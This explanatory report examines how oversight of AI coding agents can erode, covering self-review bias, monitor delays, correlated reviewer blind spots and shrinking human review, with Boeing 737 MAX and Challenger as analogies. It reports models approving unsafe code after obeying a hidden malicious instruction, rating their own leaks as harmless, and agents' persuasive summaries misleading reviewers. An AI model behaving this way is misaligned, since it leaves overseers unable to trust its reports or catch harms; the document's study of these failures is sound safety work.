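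Effects were larger in some other settings. In one, a model was five times as likely to approve unsafe code that it had written after following a malicious instruction hidden in the project. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the leak in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting models reason more did not reliably help.

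The bias was often weak or absent when the work came from another model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's fixes even when they appeared as its own earlier answer. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias seems to depend on a model continuing from work it produced itself. There were exceptions, including some tests of computer use in which ratings shifted even though the model had not generated the action. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long sessions is unknown.

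An agent's self-assessment at the end of a session is the record most exposed to this bias, because the agent writes it in the same conversation where it did the work. Developers have a reason to collect it there, since a follow-up question is simple and can reuse processing they have already paid for. They may also miss the bias if they test the reviewer on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, where it often disappears. Moving the assessment to a new conversation largely avoids the problem, even with the same model.

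Having a different model review the work also helps, because it may not share the first one's blind spots. But if it reads only the first agent's notes, it cannot discover what they leave out, and a confident explanation can influence any reader, human or AI. It needs the logs, in a form that lets it cite the entry that supports each finding.

Even then, some answers are not in the logs. If an engineer dismissed an objection under item 7 with "not now", the log doesn't show whether the objection was wrong or merely inconvenient. Neither a better summary nor a more capable model can recover that, so someone would have to ask the engineer.

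## How oversight inside an AI developer could weaken without any single failure

Oversight can weaken even when the records are accurate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how this could happen at a company that develops AI models and uses its own agents to write code. Its example is a generic developer based on current law and on the published safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This developer already has reasonable safeguards, including sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), automated monitoring, and human review of agents' code before it enters the shared codebase. Even so, people could become unable to constrain, audit, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

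### Three methods from safety engineering

In a traditional risk analysis, analysts identify which part of a system might fail and trace the consequences. Carlucci and colleagues wanted to cover accidents in which every part works as designed, so they chose three methods that examine how the parts interact.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) starts from a description of how a system is meant to operate. For each control, the analyst identifies who operates it, what they are allowed to do, and how they find out whether it worked. AI developers don't publish such a description, so the researchers compiled one and looked for gaps.

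Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying when an action by someone in control, or a failure to act, would be dangerous. For example, a safety team may be right to stop an agent but do it too late. OpenAI has reported that its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that review happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent could finish a harmful change well before then, and other agents could already be building on it.

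Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine whether ordinary variation can add up to a serious failure. For example, a developer writes a vague instruction, the agent makes a reasonable guess, the reviewer is in a hurry, and the monitor's warning arrives after the merge. All of these are common, and none would count as a breakdown by itself.

### Policies without a named owner

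The public documents describe how developers enforce rules on agents, through access controls, lists of permitted commands, sandboxes, and automated tests that flag changes affecting security. They don't cover who writes or updates the policies these mechanisms enforce. A sandbox that works perfectly can still enforce a policy that has become too permissive.

Suppose one team at an AI developer lets agents edit the file that lists which tests run, because this saves time. A month later, another team lets small edits to settings files go in without human review. Each exception is easy to defend, but together they let an agent turn off a test without anyone looking. Code review wouldn't reveal the problem, because reviewers judge one change at a time.

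Carlucci and colleagues also found no named owner for several other duties, including pausing or restricting a model and carrying out the catastrophic-risk assessments that California's SB 53 requires. One executive can authorize temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but the researchers found nobody with matching authority to narrow a deployment. That finding seems somewhat overstated, because their own table gives the same executive authority over scaling decisions, which include restricting the scope of deployment. The documents do not specify who can pull back a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

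These are gaps in public documents, and a company may well have an owner for each policy without saying so. If so, outsiders can't check whether that owner ever reviews the exceptions together.

### Four patterns of gradual weakening

The FRAM analysis produced four patterns, of which correlated control drift matters most for rule revision. A developer's policies set the agents' instructions and permissions, the code review requirements, and the alert thresholds. Over weeks and months, staff grant more and more permission exceptions. They remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, though those rules may still be needed. Review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows, so each change gets less attention. Nobody updates the agents' instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as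 the wish to work faster and see fewer false alarms, so the checks tend to weaken together.

In the researchers' model, people set the policies without being influenced by anything the agents write. Letting agents help revise the policies could make the drift worse. If one agent reads a month of overstated success reports and then drafts changes to permissions, review requirements and alert thresholds, the same error affects all three.

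A model upgrade can weaken oversight immediately, because the new model behaves differently while the monitor's thresholds still fit the old one. Upgrading the reviewer can also cause it to miss problems that the old one caught. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 open-source code changes, each with a bug that people had confirmed. Some newer models caught more bugs overall but missed some that an older model had caught, with regressions of up to 8.9%.

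In another pattern, codebase saturation, agents' own code and tests become the standard for judging later work. Suppose the invented company's coding agent assumes that a timed-out payment has failed, although the bank may still take the money. The agent writes code that charges the card again and a test that expects the second charge. The change satisfies item 7 because it includes a test for a failed payment. Months later an engineer corrects the code, the test fails, and an agent told to fix the failure restores the double charge.

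Yang and colleagues saw a small version of this in a change to the search software Elasticsearch, where a review agent used the faulty line as its standard for correct code and focused on other parts of the file. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an external specification can only check code against itself. If someone who knows how the bank behaves wrote down what the payment code should do, the engineer and the reviewer would both have something besides the code to check against.

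In the remaining pattern, the agent's explanation sways the reviewer's judgement. Agents submit their code with an account of what it does and why. A reviewer who reads the account first may check only whether the code matches it, not whether the account is right. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect even careful people, and it affects AI reviewers as well. In a change to the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model Yang and colleagues tested endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both said it did what was intended. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. A company could easily try this by showing reviewers the code before the explanation.

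### Why a shared direction matters

Suppose a harmful change has to get past four checks, each of which misses 10% of problems. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss the same problem is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The table shows what happens to 10,000 problems when the miss rates change.

| Situation | Miss rate of each check | Share that passes all four | Problems out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
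| Starting point | 10% | 0.01% | 1 |
| One check loosens | 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.02% | 2 |
| Two checks loosen and two tighten | 20%, 20%, 5%, 5% | 0.01% | 1 |
| All four loosen | 20% | 0.16% | 16 |
| All four loosen and share a blind spot | 20% | 10% | 1,001 |
| All four loosen and miss exactly the same problems | 20% | 20% | 2,000 |

When some checks loosen and others tighten, the effects can cancel out. But when the miss rates of all four checks double, sixteen times as many problems get through (2⁴), though someone looking at any single check would see only a doubling.

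A shared blind spot does far more damage. In the fifth row, all four checks fail to recognize the same tenth of problems, and each independently misses about 11% of the rest. Each check still misses 20% of problems overall, but nearly all the protection from having four checks is gone.

Carlucci and colleagues don't distinguish these two effects when they describe drift as ending with "the same problems passing through everything." Looser checks don't necessarily miss the same problems, but they do if they all loosen for the same kind of work, for instance if every check starts skipping changes of fewer than 50 lines. An organization that approves several exceptions should therefore ask whether they all exempt the same kind of work.

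### How much real checks overlap

The study by Yang and colleagues can be used to estimate how much the bugs missed by human and AI reviewers overlap. By design, human reviewers had caught half of the study's bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The best review agent caught 71.9% in its first five comments. Together, the people and the agent caught 82.1%, less than the 86% expected if their misses were independent. The agent missed about 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of those they had missed, so some bugs are hard for both. The real overlap may be larger, because the test can't include bugs that nobody found.

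AI reviewers also catch some errors that other AI reviewers miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. As with the clinical notes, missing material was the hardest to detect, even with several AI reviewers.

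Using more capable models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes mostly from multiple-choice questions and doesn't measure how often two code reviewers overlook the same bug, but it is a good reason to measure that overlap before relying on a calculation like the one in the table's first row.

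### Whether the drift actually happens

Carlucci and colleagues don't show that oversight inside an AI developer actually weakens this way. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, but they had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done. A language model suggested some of the candidate patterns, and the researchers discarded two patterns that did not hold up. They acknowledge that other analysts could draw different conclusions from the same documents, and decline to rank the hazards by likelihood.

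They also assume that everyone, including the agents, is doing their best under imperfect conditions. This makes the drift more plausible, because it requires no bad intent, but the analysis therefore doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

There is some evidence for individual parts of the pattern. Permission exceptions accumulate in Claude Code, where nearly half of users had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. These users are mostly customers, so the figures don't show how an AI developer's own safety staff behave. Claude Code's auto mode also limits the effect by ignoring the broadest of these rules while it is on. Carlucci and colleagues give no example or source for the removal of silent monitoring rules.

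Oversight can also grow stronger. People often tighten controls after an incident, and the researchers' list of scenarios includes overcorrection. Better models can also strengthen a check without anyone changing a rule. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the catch rate of the best review agent rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. If a developer's reviewer improved that much, the developer could grant quite a few exceptions and still catch more than before. Gains on public code may not carry over fully to private code, though, since performance was up to 25.5% lower on two large private codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project.

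### Human approval when there is too much to read

The best evidence on rising volume comes from a software company that had ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 of its pull requests. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

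These percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. People commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100, so they reviewed more than before. But the number with no human reviewer rose from 11 to about 99.

The study found no obvious harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and can't rule out a slow decline. The AI reviewers may also have made up for the lost human attention. Towards the end of the study, the company chose to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so at least part of the shift was deliberate.

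*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, and AI alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. People may have read some of the code without leaving a record. But in projects that received both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing them at similar rates, about 30% and 31% respectively.

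People's behavior in those reviews seems to differ more. In the same projects, 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that comments aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of human feedback on human-written code but 17% on agent-written code. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. People may spend less of the review trying to understand agents' work, though they evidently don't approve it without checking.

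*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that human review of agents' code has become a rubber stamp. It proposes that an independent agent review the code and that people step in only when agents flag uncertainty or a change exceeds a set risk threshold. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, supports this conclusion. But the proposal would make the risk threshold one of the company's most important process rules. If the threshold were too high, the people who might have noticed the error would never see the changes that revealed it. Yang and colleagues are more cautious, supporting review without people only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For all other changes, they want an accountable person to make the final decision.

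Weak approval could also affect how future agents behave. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success when they train agents, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Agents would then produce more of them, making review even harder. The paper presents this as a risk but doesn't demonstrate it. It also suggests ways to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, such as planting known errors in agents' work and checking whether review times rise when the work is more complex.

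### What Carlucci and colleagues want disclosed

A published safety framework can show that a control exists, but not whether it still works a year later. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want developers to report operational measures regularly. These include monitoring coverage of agent activity, the time taken to act on an alert, the number of pull requests agents produce relative to human review capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of permission and sandbox exceptions.

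Some of these details would help an attacker, so the researchers propose two levels of disclosure. The public would get totals or redacted figures in safety reports. A designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted company, would get the full data in confidence.

The age of exceptions is a particularly useful measure, since a growing number of old ones would suggest that nobody reconsiders them. But the list mostly tracks controls one at a time, and in the worked example the harm comes from their combination. An auditor would also need to know how many problems get past every check. A developer could estimate this by planting known problems and counting how many no check catches.

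## Boeing, the FAA and regulatory capture

An outside auditor can come to depend on the company it audits. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, congressional investigators concluded that regulatory capture had weakened the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certified the plane. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. AI agents now help check the work of agents in a similar way.

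### Influence with and without intent

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it primarily for their own benefit. He argued that a powerful industry would seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, controls on substitute products and fixed prices. One of his examples was the weight limits that US states set for trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroads. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now closely associate it with the idea.

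Stigler described industries that mostly wanted regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that an industry may also capture a regulator to weaken its rules or enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. They think people allege capture too readily, so they ask investigators to explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A policy that benefits the industry doesn't prove capture, because it could also result from mistakes or bureaucratic drift.

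*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls this definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss concede that even their best American example, the board that once controlled which airlines could enter the market, may not fully satisfy it. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Regulation under weak capture does less good than it could but is still better than none. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely.

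*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how an industry can gain influence over a regulator through the volume of information it submits. When a US agency writes a technical rule, such as a limit on pollution, the law requires it to consider everything that interested parties submit. But the law doesn't limit how much they submit or make them pay for the time officials spend reading it. A well-funded industry can keep sending studies, comments and petitions for years. Groups that represent the public can't afford to keep up and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from the industry, which can also threaten to sue. Wagner calls the lack of limits "filter failure" and contrasts it with courts, which impose page limits on lawyers. According to Wagner, information capture can occur even when officials are determined to resist industry pressure and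 no company is trying to manipulate them.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The fullest account of the 737 MAX case is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. It also cites the Transportation Department's Inspector General and the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned to examine the certification.

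The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, some of them manufacturers' employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the FAA set up a program, fully introduced in 2009, that lets experienced companies appoint and manage these people themselves. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of them, known as authorized representatives, who judged on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its requirements.

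The FAA office that oversaw the representatives had 45 staff, according to the technical review. Of these, 24 were engineers, or about one for every 60 representatives, and six of the engineers were senior. Representatives also had to go through Boeing managers and advisers to reach the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists received. This saved the FAA time but made it harder for a worried representative to reach someone there. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

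The FAA meant to delegate the review of low-risk and well-understood designs to Boeing and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The tasks it handed over after 2013 included reviewing safety documents about a new flight-control function called MCAS. The House committee attributes the extensive delegation to a shortage of FAA staff. But even with enough staff, the FAA would have needed to know which features were new or critical, and it relied on Boeing for much of that knowledge.

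### What Boeing knew and what the FAA learned

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. It activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March.

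The committee traced several warnings and decisions inside Boeing that the FAA apparently knew nothing about at the time.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the situation "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four representatives who knew of the result told the FAA |
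| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed | No evidence that the representative told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail surface at low speed | Hours later, officials unaware of the redesign agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual |
| 2016 | A representative asked whether pilots could handle repeated activations and what faulty sensor data would do | The representative did not pass these concerns to the FAA |

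According to minutes of the 2013 meeting, Boeing chose the description because there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if it emphasized that MCAS was new. The wording could therefore affect how closely the FAA examined the function.

In March 2016, FAA officials agreed to remove MCAS from the manual without knowing that Boeing had just made it more powerful, and they didn't find out until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the change with its request to remove MCAS from the manual. It concluded, citing the technical review, that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the plane's other controls.

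The representative's questions in 2016 were about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, which became central causes of both crashes. In 2015, someone at Boeing had already asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. People checking the design had noticed the danger, but their concerns stayed inside Boeing and didn't lead to adequate changes. In some cases, not telling the FAA broke no rule, because representatives weren't required to report such concerns.

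### Whether it was capture

The House committee attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Some of its evidence meets the standard that Carpenter and Moss propose. The public interest is easy to state here, since passengers need an airliner that one faulty sensor can't bring down. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787, another Boeing airliner. The committee says they did this at Boeing's behest. Because the managers rejected their specialists' warnings, these decisions are better evidence of capture than anything the FAA did about MCAS.

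The MCAS evidence shows that Boeing staff intended to limit scrutiny, but a regulator that lacks information isn't necessarily captured. The officials who changed the manual didn't know about the danger from the redesign, so they couldn't have put Boeing's interests ahead of it. The growth in delegated tasks isn't clear evidence of capture either. It helped Boeing, but a shortage of FAA staff could have caused it without any pressure from the company.

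Other evidence points to pressure. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a later survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether the plane could fly again. This was direct action by the company, but it happened after the crashes, so it can't explain the original certification.

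Wagner's theory fits the MCAS evidence better in one respect, because it doesn't depend on officials having favoured Boeing. It needs some adjustment, since Wagner mainly discusses agencies that receive too much information, and the FAA received too little about MCAS. But Wagner also counts secrecy among the burdens that one party can impose on others. Whether the agency receives too much information or too little, the party under review largely controls what the reviewer can find out.

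### The case for delegation

Regulators around the world delegate certification work to manufacturers because a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than outsiders do. The FAA also lacks the staff to do all the work itself. According to Inspector General figures cited by the House committee, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. If the FAA took all of that work back with its existing staff, it would have to review each task less carefully or certify far fewer aircraft.

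Defenders of delegation also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, cited a similar record even after both MAX crashes. But these figures leave out the crashes, because neither airline was American. The record also reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, and many planes then in service were designed before the current form of delegation began. It is good evidence that flying in the US was safe, but it does little to show that companies should choose the people who approve their designs.

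A better defence of delegation is that the FAA can safely delegate most work if it examines the riskiest parts early. In February 2017, a month before the agency certified the 737 MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to move resources from early reviews to audits after certification. They warned that these audits were unlikely to find unsafe features and that planes would be carrying passengers in the meantime. The unions had jobs to protect, but the Inspector General had also found that FAA oversight often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems.

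Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve anyone a company newly selects to act on the agency's behalf, and makes it an offence for company supervisors to interfere with the work of people in that role. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it can delegate a decision that a critical feature of an airliner's design meets safety standards. This requirement addresses the assumption about pilots' reactions that failed in the MAX.

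Changing the law did not immediately give the FAA more capacity. In February 2021 the Inspector General found that the agency still did not oversee Boeing's representatives thoroughly and had limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, quotes the auditors' conclusion that "much work remains".

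The FAA also cut back Boeing's authority to certify that individual finished planes are safe to fly, which is separate from approving their design. It withdrew this authority for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, then partly restored it in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternating weeks. Alternating has an advantage over full delegation because the FAA's inspectors keep practising the task and can compare their findings with Boeing's.

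### How far the comparison with agents holds

Applying this work to process rules is an inference, because neither the capture theorists nor the MAX investigators wrote about AI agents. The regulator's dependence on the regulated party for information carries over most directly, because it can weaken oversight even if the agents have no motive to weaken it. The manager who narrowed item 7 of the invented company's checklist relied on the agents' notes, much as FAA officials relied on Boeing's account of MCAS.

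The 2013 meeting suggests a precaution for a company that sends major changes to a person and lets minor ones through after an AI review. If the coding agent decides whether its own change is "minor", it also helps decide who checks it. Ordinary code could classify the change instead, based on which files the change affects and what they control. The code shouldn't rely on length alone, because a one-line edit can cause a customer to be charged twice.

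The redesign of MCAS also suggests recording the assumptions behind an approval. Suppose the manager narrows item 7 while a person still approves every release of payment code, and two months later another team lets agents release that code themselves. The manager's decision may have been reasonable when it was made, but the safeguard it depended on is gone. If the company had recorded that assumption with the approval, it could have reopened the decision when the release process changed.

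Faults found by review agents could also go unreported, as happened at Boeing in 2016. In Lopopolo's project, the coding agent may reject a reviewer's comments and people mostly review after the merge, so a review agent might find a serious fault without any person hearing of it in time. Wahi separates the agent that proposes a change from the one that judges it, but that wouldn't fix this problem if the coding agent controlled what people heard about the review. The company could send serious unresolved objections straight to an engineer, but it would have to send no more than the engineer can read.

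Wagner's idea of filter failure also applies to AI agents. An agent can write a 40-page case for a new checklist in minutes, but the manager then has to read it. A page limit would help, but a short summary can leave out the fact that matters, as Boeing's description of MCAS did. The limit should therefore apply to the argument, with the evidence available in the original records. Wagner also suggests appointing advocates for people who can't take part. At the invented company, engineers annoyed by item 7 can dismiss the objections raised under it, but customers who might be charged twice have no such way to express their view. The company could ask an engineer or an unrelated model to argue for keeping the item.

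Career incentives and lobbying don't affect AI agents in the same way. A Boeing representative might fear for a job or a promotion, and Boeing could take a dispute to more senior FAA officials, but an agent has no salary to lose and no political allies. Training may still have given it a tendency to prefer lighter checks. A company can test for that by giving the same agent thousands of cases and changing one detail at a time, which the FAA could not do with Boeing's engineers.

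Managers who use AI agents want faster releases, and a company that sells both a coding agent and a review agent profits when customers trust both. If such a company deliberately persuaded customers to loosen their checks against the customers' own interests, that would resemble capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, with the customer in the regulator's place. Their definition requires intent, so it would not cover oversight that weakened without anyone intending it.

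A company also has more authority over its agents than the FAA had over Boeing, and it can change their instructions or withdraw their permissions in minutes. But it will find it much harder to resume doing the checks if too few of its engineers still know how.

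## Challenger and the lessons organizations draw from success

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA already had the warnings in its records, whereas at Boeing, people who knew about a danger did not tell the regulator. NASA staff inspected the boosters after almost every flight, discussed the damage in formal reviews, and over four years came to accept it.

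The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected no hot gas to reach the rings. The Rogers Commission, which conducted the official investigation, traces how that expectation changed in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

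| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the top review for the next flight or entered it in the tracking system |
| February 1984 | Erosion at two joints | NASA accepted further erosion, calculating a maximum of 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Soot got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
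| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

By 1984, reviewers were asking whether the damage to the rings would stay below a limit, and no longer why gas was reaching them. The margin between the calculated maximum and the laboratory result was about 5%. The next year, one ring lost nearly twice the calculated maximum.

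Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall center, said the leak test on that joint had used too little pressure to reveal a ring that couldn't seal. Later tests of such joints used twice as much. But the test also helped damage the rings, because it blew holes in the putty that shielded them, and engineers knew that hot gas came through those holes. As the test pressure at the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

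Under Marshall's written definition, a launch constraint stayed in force until staff had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a looser test to the commission. Reviewers had to consider whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience and whether the earlier reasons for accepting it still held. He waived the constraint for each of the six flights, although five came back with new signs of heat on the rings. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

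In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. A Marshall director reportedly wanted old problems closed. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request but that staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed on 23 January. Challenger launched five days later, and no open constraint appeared in its review.

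### Moving rules or deliberate choices

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade in the archives, at first looking for misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she used rule violations as her test for it. She concluded that most of the apparent violations had followed NASA's procedures, which made a waiver a formal decision with a written justification. She called the process the normalization of deviance. People encounter something their standards don't allow for, find a technical reason to tolerate it, and see the next flight return safely. They come to see the damage as normal and judge the next anomaly against that experience, so the rule changes without anyone having to break it.

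The rival interpretation holds managers more directly responsible. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Much of the support for this view comes from the evening before the launch, when forecasters expected temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit. On a telephone call, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Marshall's George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation. Motherboard reports that Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer on the call, recalled Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until "next April". Thiokol's managers discussed the decision off the line for half an hour. One told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to put on his "management hat", and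 the company then recommended launching.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening it felt it had to prove the motor wouldn't work. It couldn't prove that, because every damaged joint had held so far. No safety specialist was on the call because, the Rogers Commission found, no one had thought to invite one.

The evidence from earlier years fits Vaughan's account better. Engineers had accepted the risk too. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions. The commission itself found that the managers closest to the boosters seemed not to believe the risk was critical. NASA could also delay a launch when it recognized a danger, and had called off an attempt because of crosswinds on the same day Boisjoly argued against launching.

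Vaughan's account explains less about who knew of the joint's problems. NASA required staff to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but they didn't. Two officials said that NASA approved a waiver for the joint in March 1983, less than a week before a launch, so that the flight could go ahead, though the official who signed it denied any connection between the two. Vaughan's explanation is compatible with one based on schedule pressure. Years of normalization made the damage look tolerable, and schedule pressure helped reverse the burden of proof on the evening before Challenger's launch. An audit that only checked for proper signatures would have missed most of the normalization.

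Even the engineers' proposed limit shows how a track record can become a standard. The flight at 53°F had produced the worst soot they had seen, but because it returned safely, 53°F became the lowest launch temperature they were willing to defend.

### The flights left out of the comparison

Boisjoly argued on the call that cold made the seals worse. Someone replied that there was also soot behind a ring after a flight at 75°F. Those on the call discussed only flights with damage. Seven flights had damage to the joints between booster segments, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. From those numbers alone, temperature doesn't seem to matter much.

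The pattern looks different when the undamaged flights are included. The Rogers Commission counted 20 flights at 66°F or above, but one of them can't be classified because its boosters were lost at sea. Excluding it leaves 23 of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger.

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
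| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 | 16% |

Warm flights contributed almost half of the damage because there were so many of them. If temperature had no effect and seven of the 23 flights suffered damage at random, the chance that all four of the coldest would be among them is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004,

or about one in 250. That overstates the evidence somewhat, because anyone drawing the line between 63 and 66°F has already seen where the damage falls. But a model that uses every temperature needs no such line.

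The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted one in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), which the University of Waterloo uses to teach students what can go wrong when they judge a trend from part of the data. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with some other quantity. Let *p* be the chance of heat damage to any one of the six primary rings between segments, and *t* the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Their fit was

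log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*.

Each one-degree drop in temperature raises the odds of damage by about 12%. At 60°F, the formula gives each O-ring a 14% chance of damage, or roughly one damaged ring per flight. At 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch, the chance is 82%, or about five damaged rings out of six.

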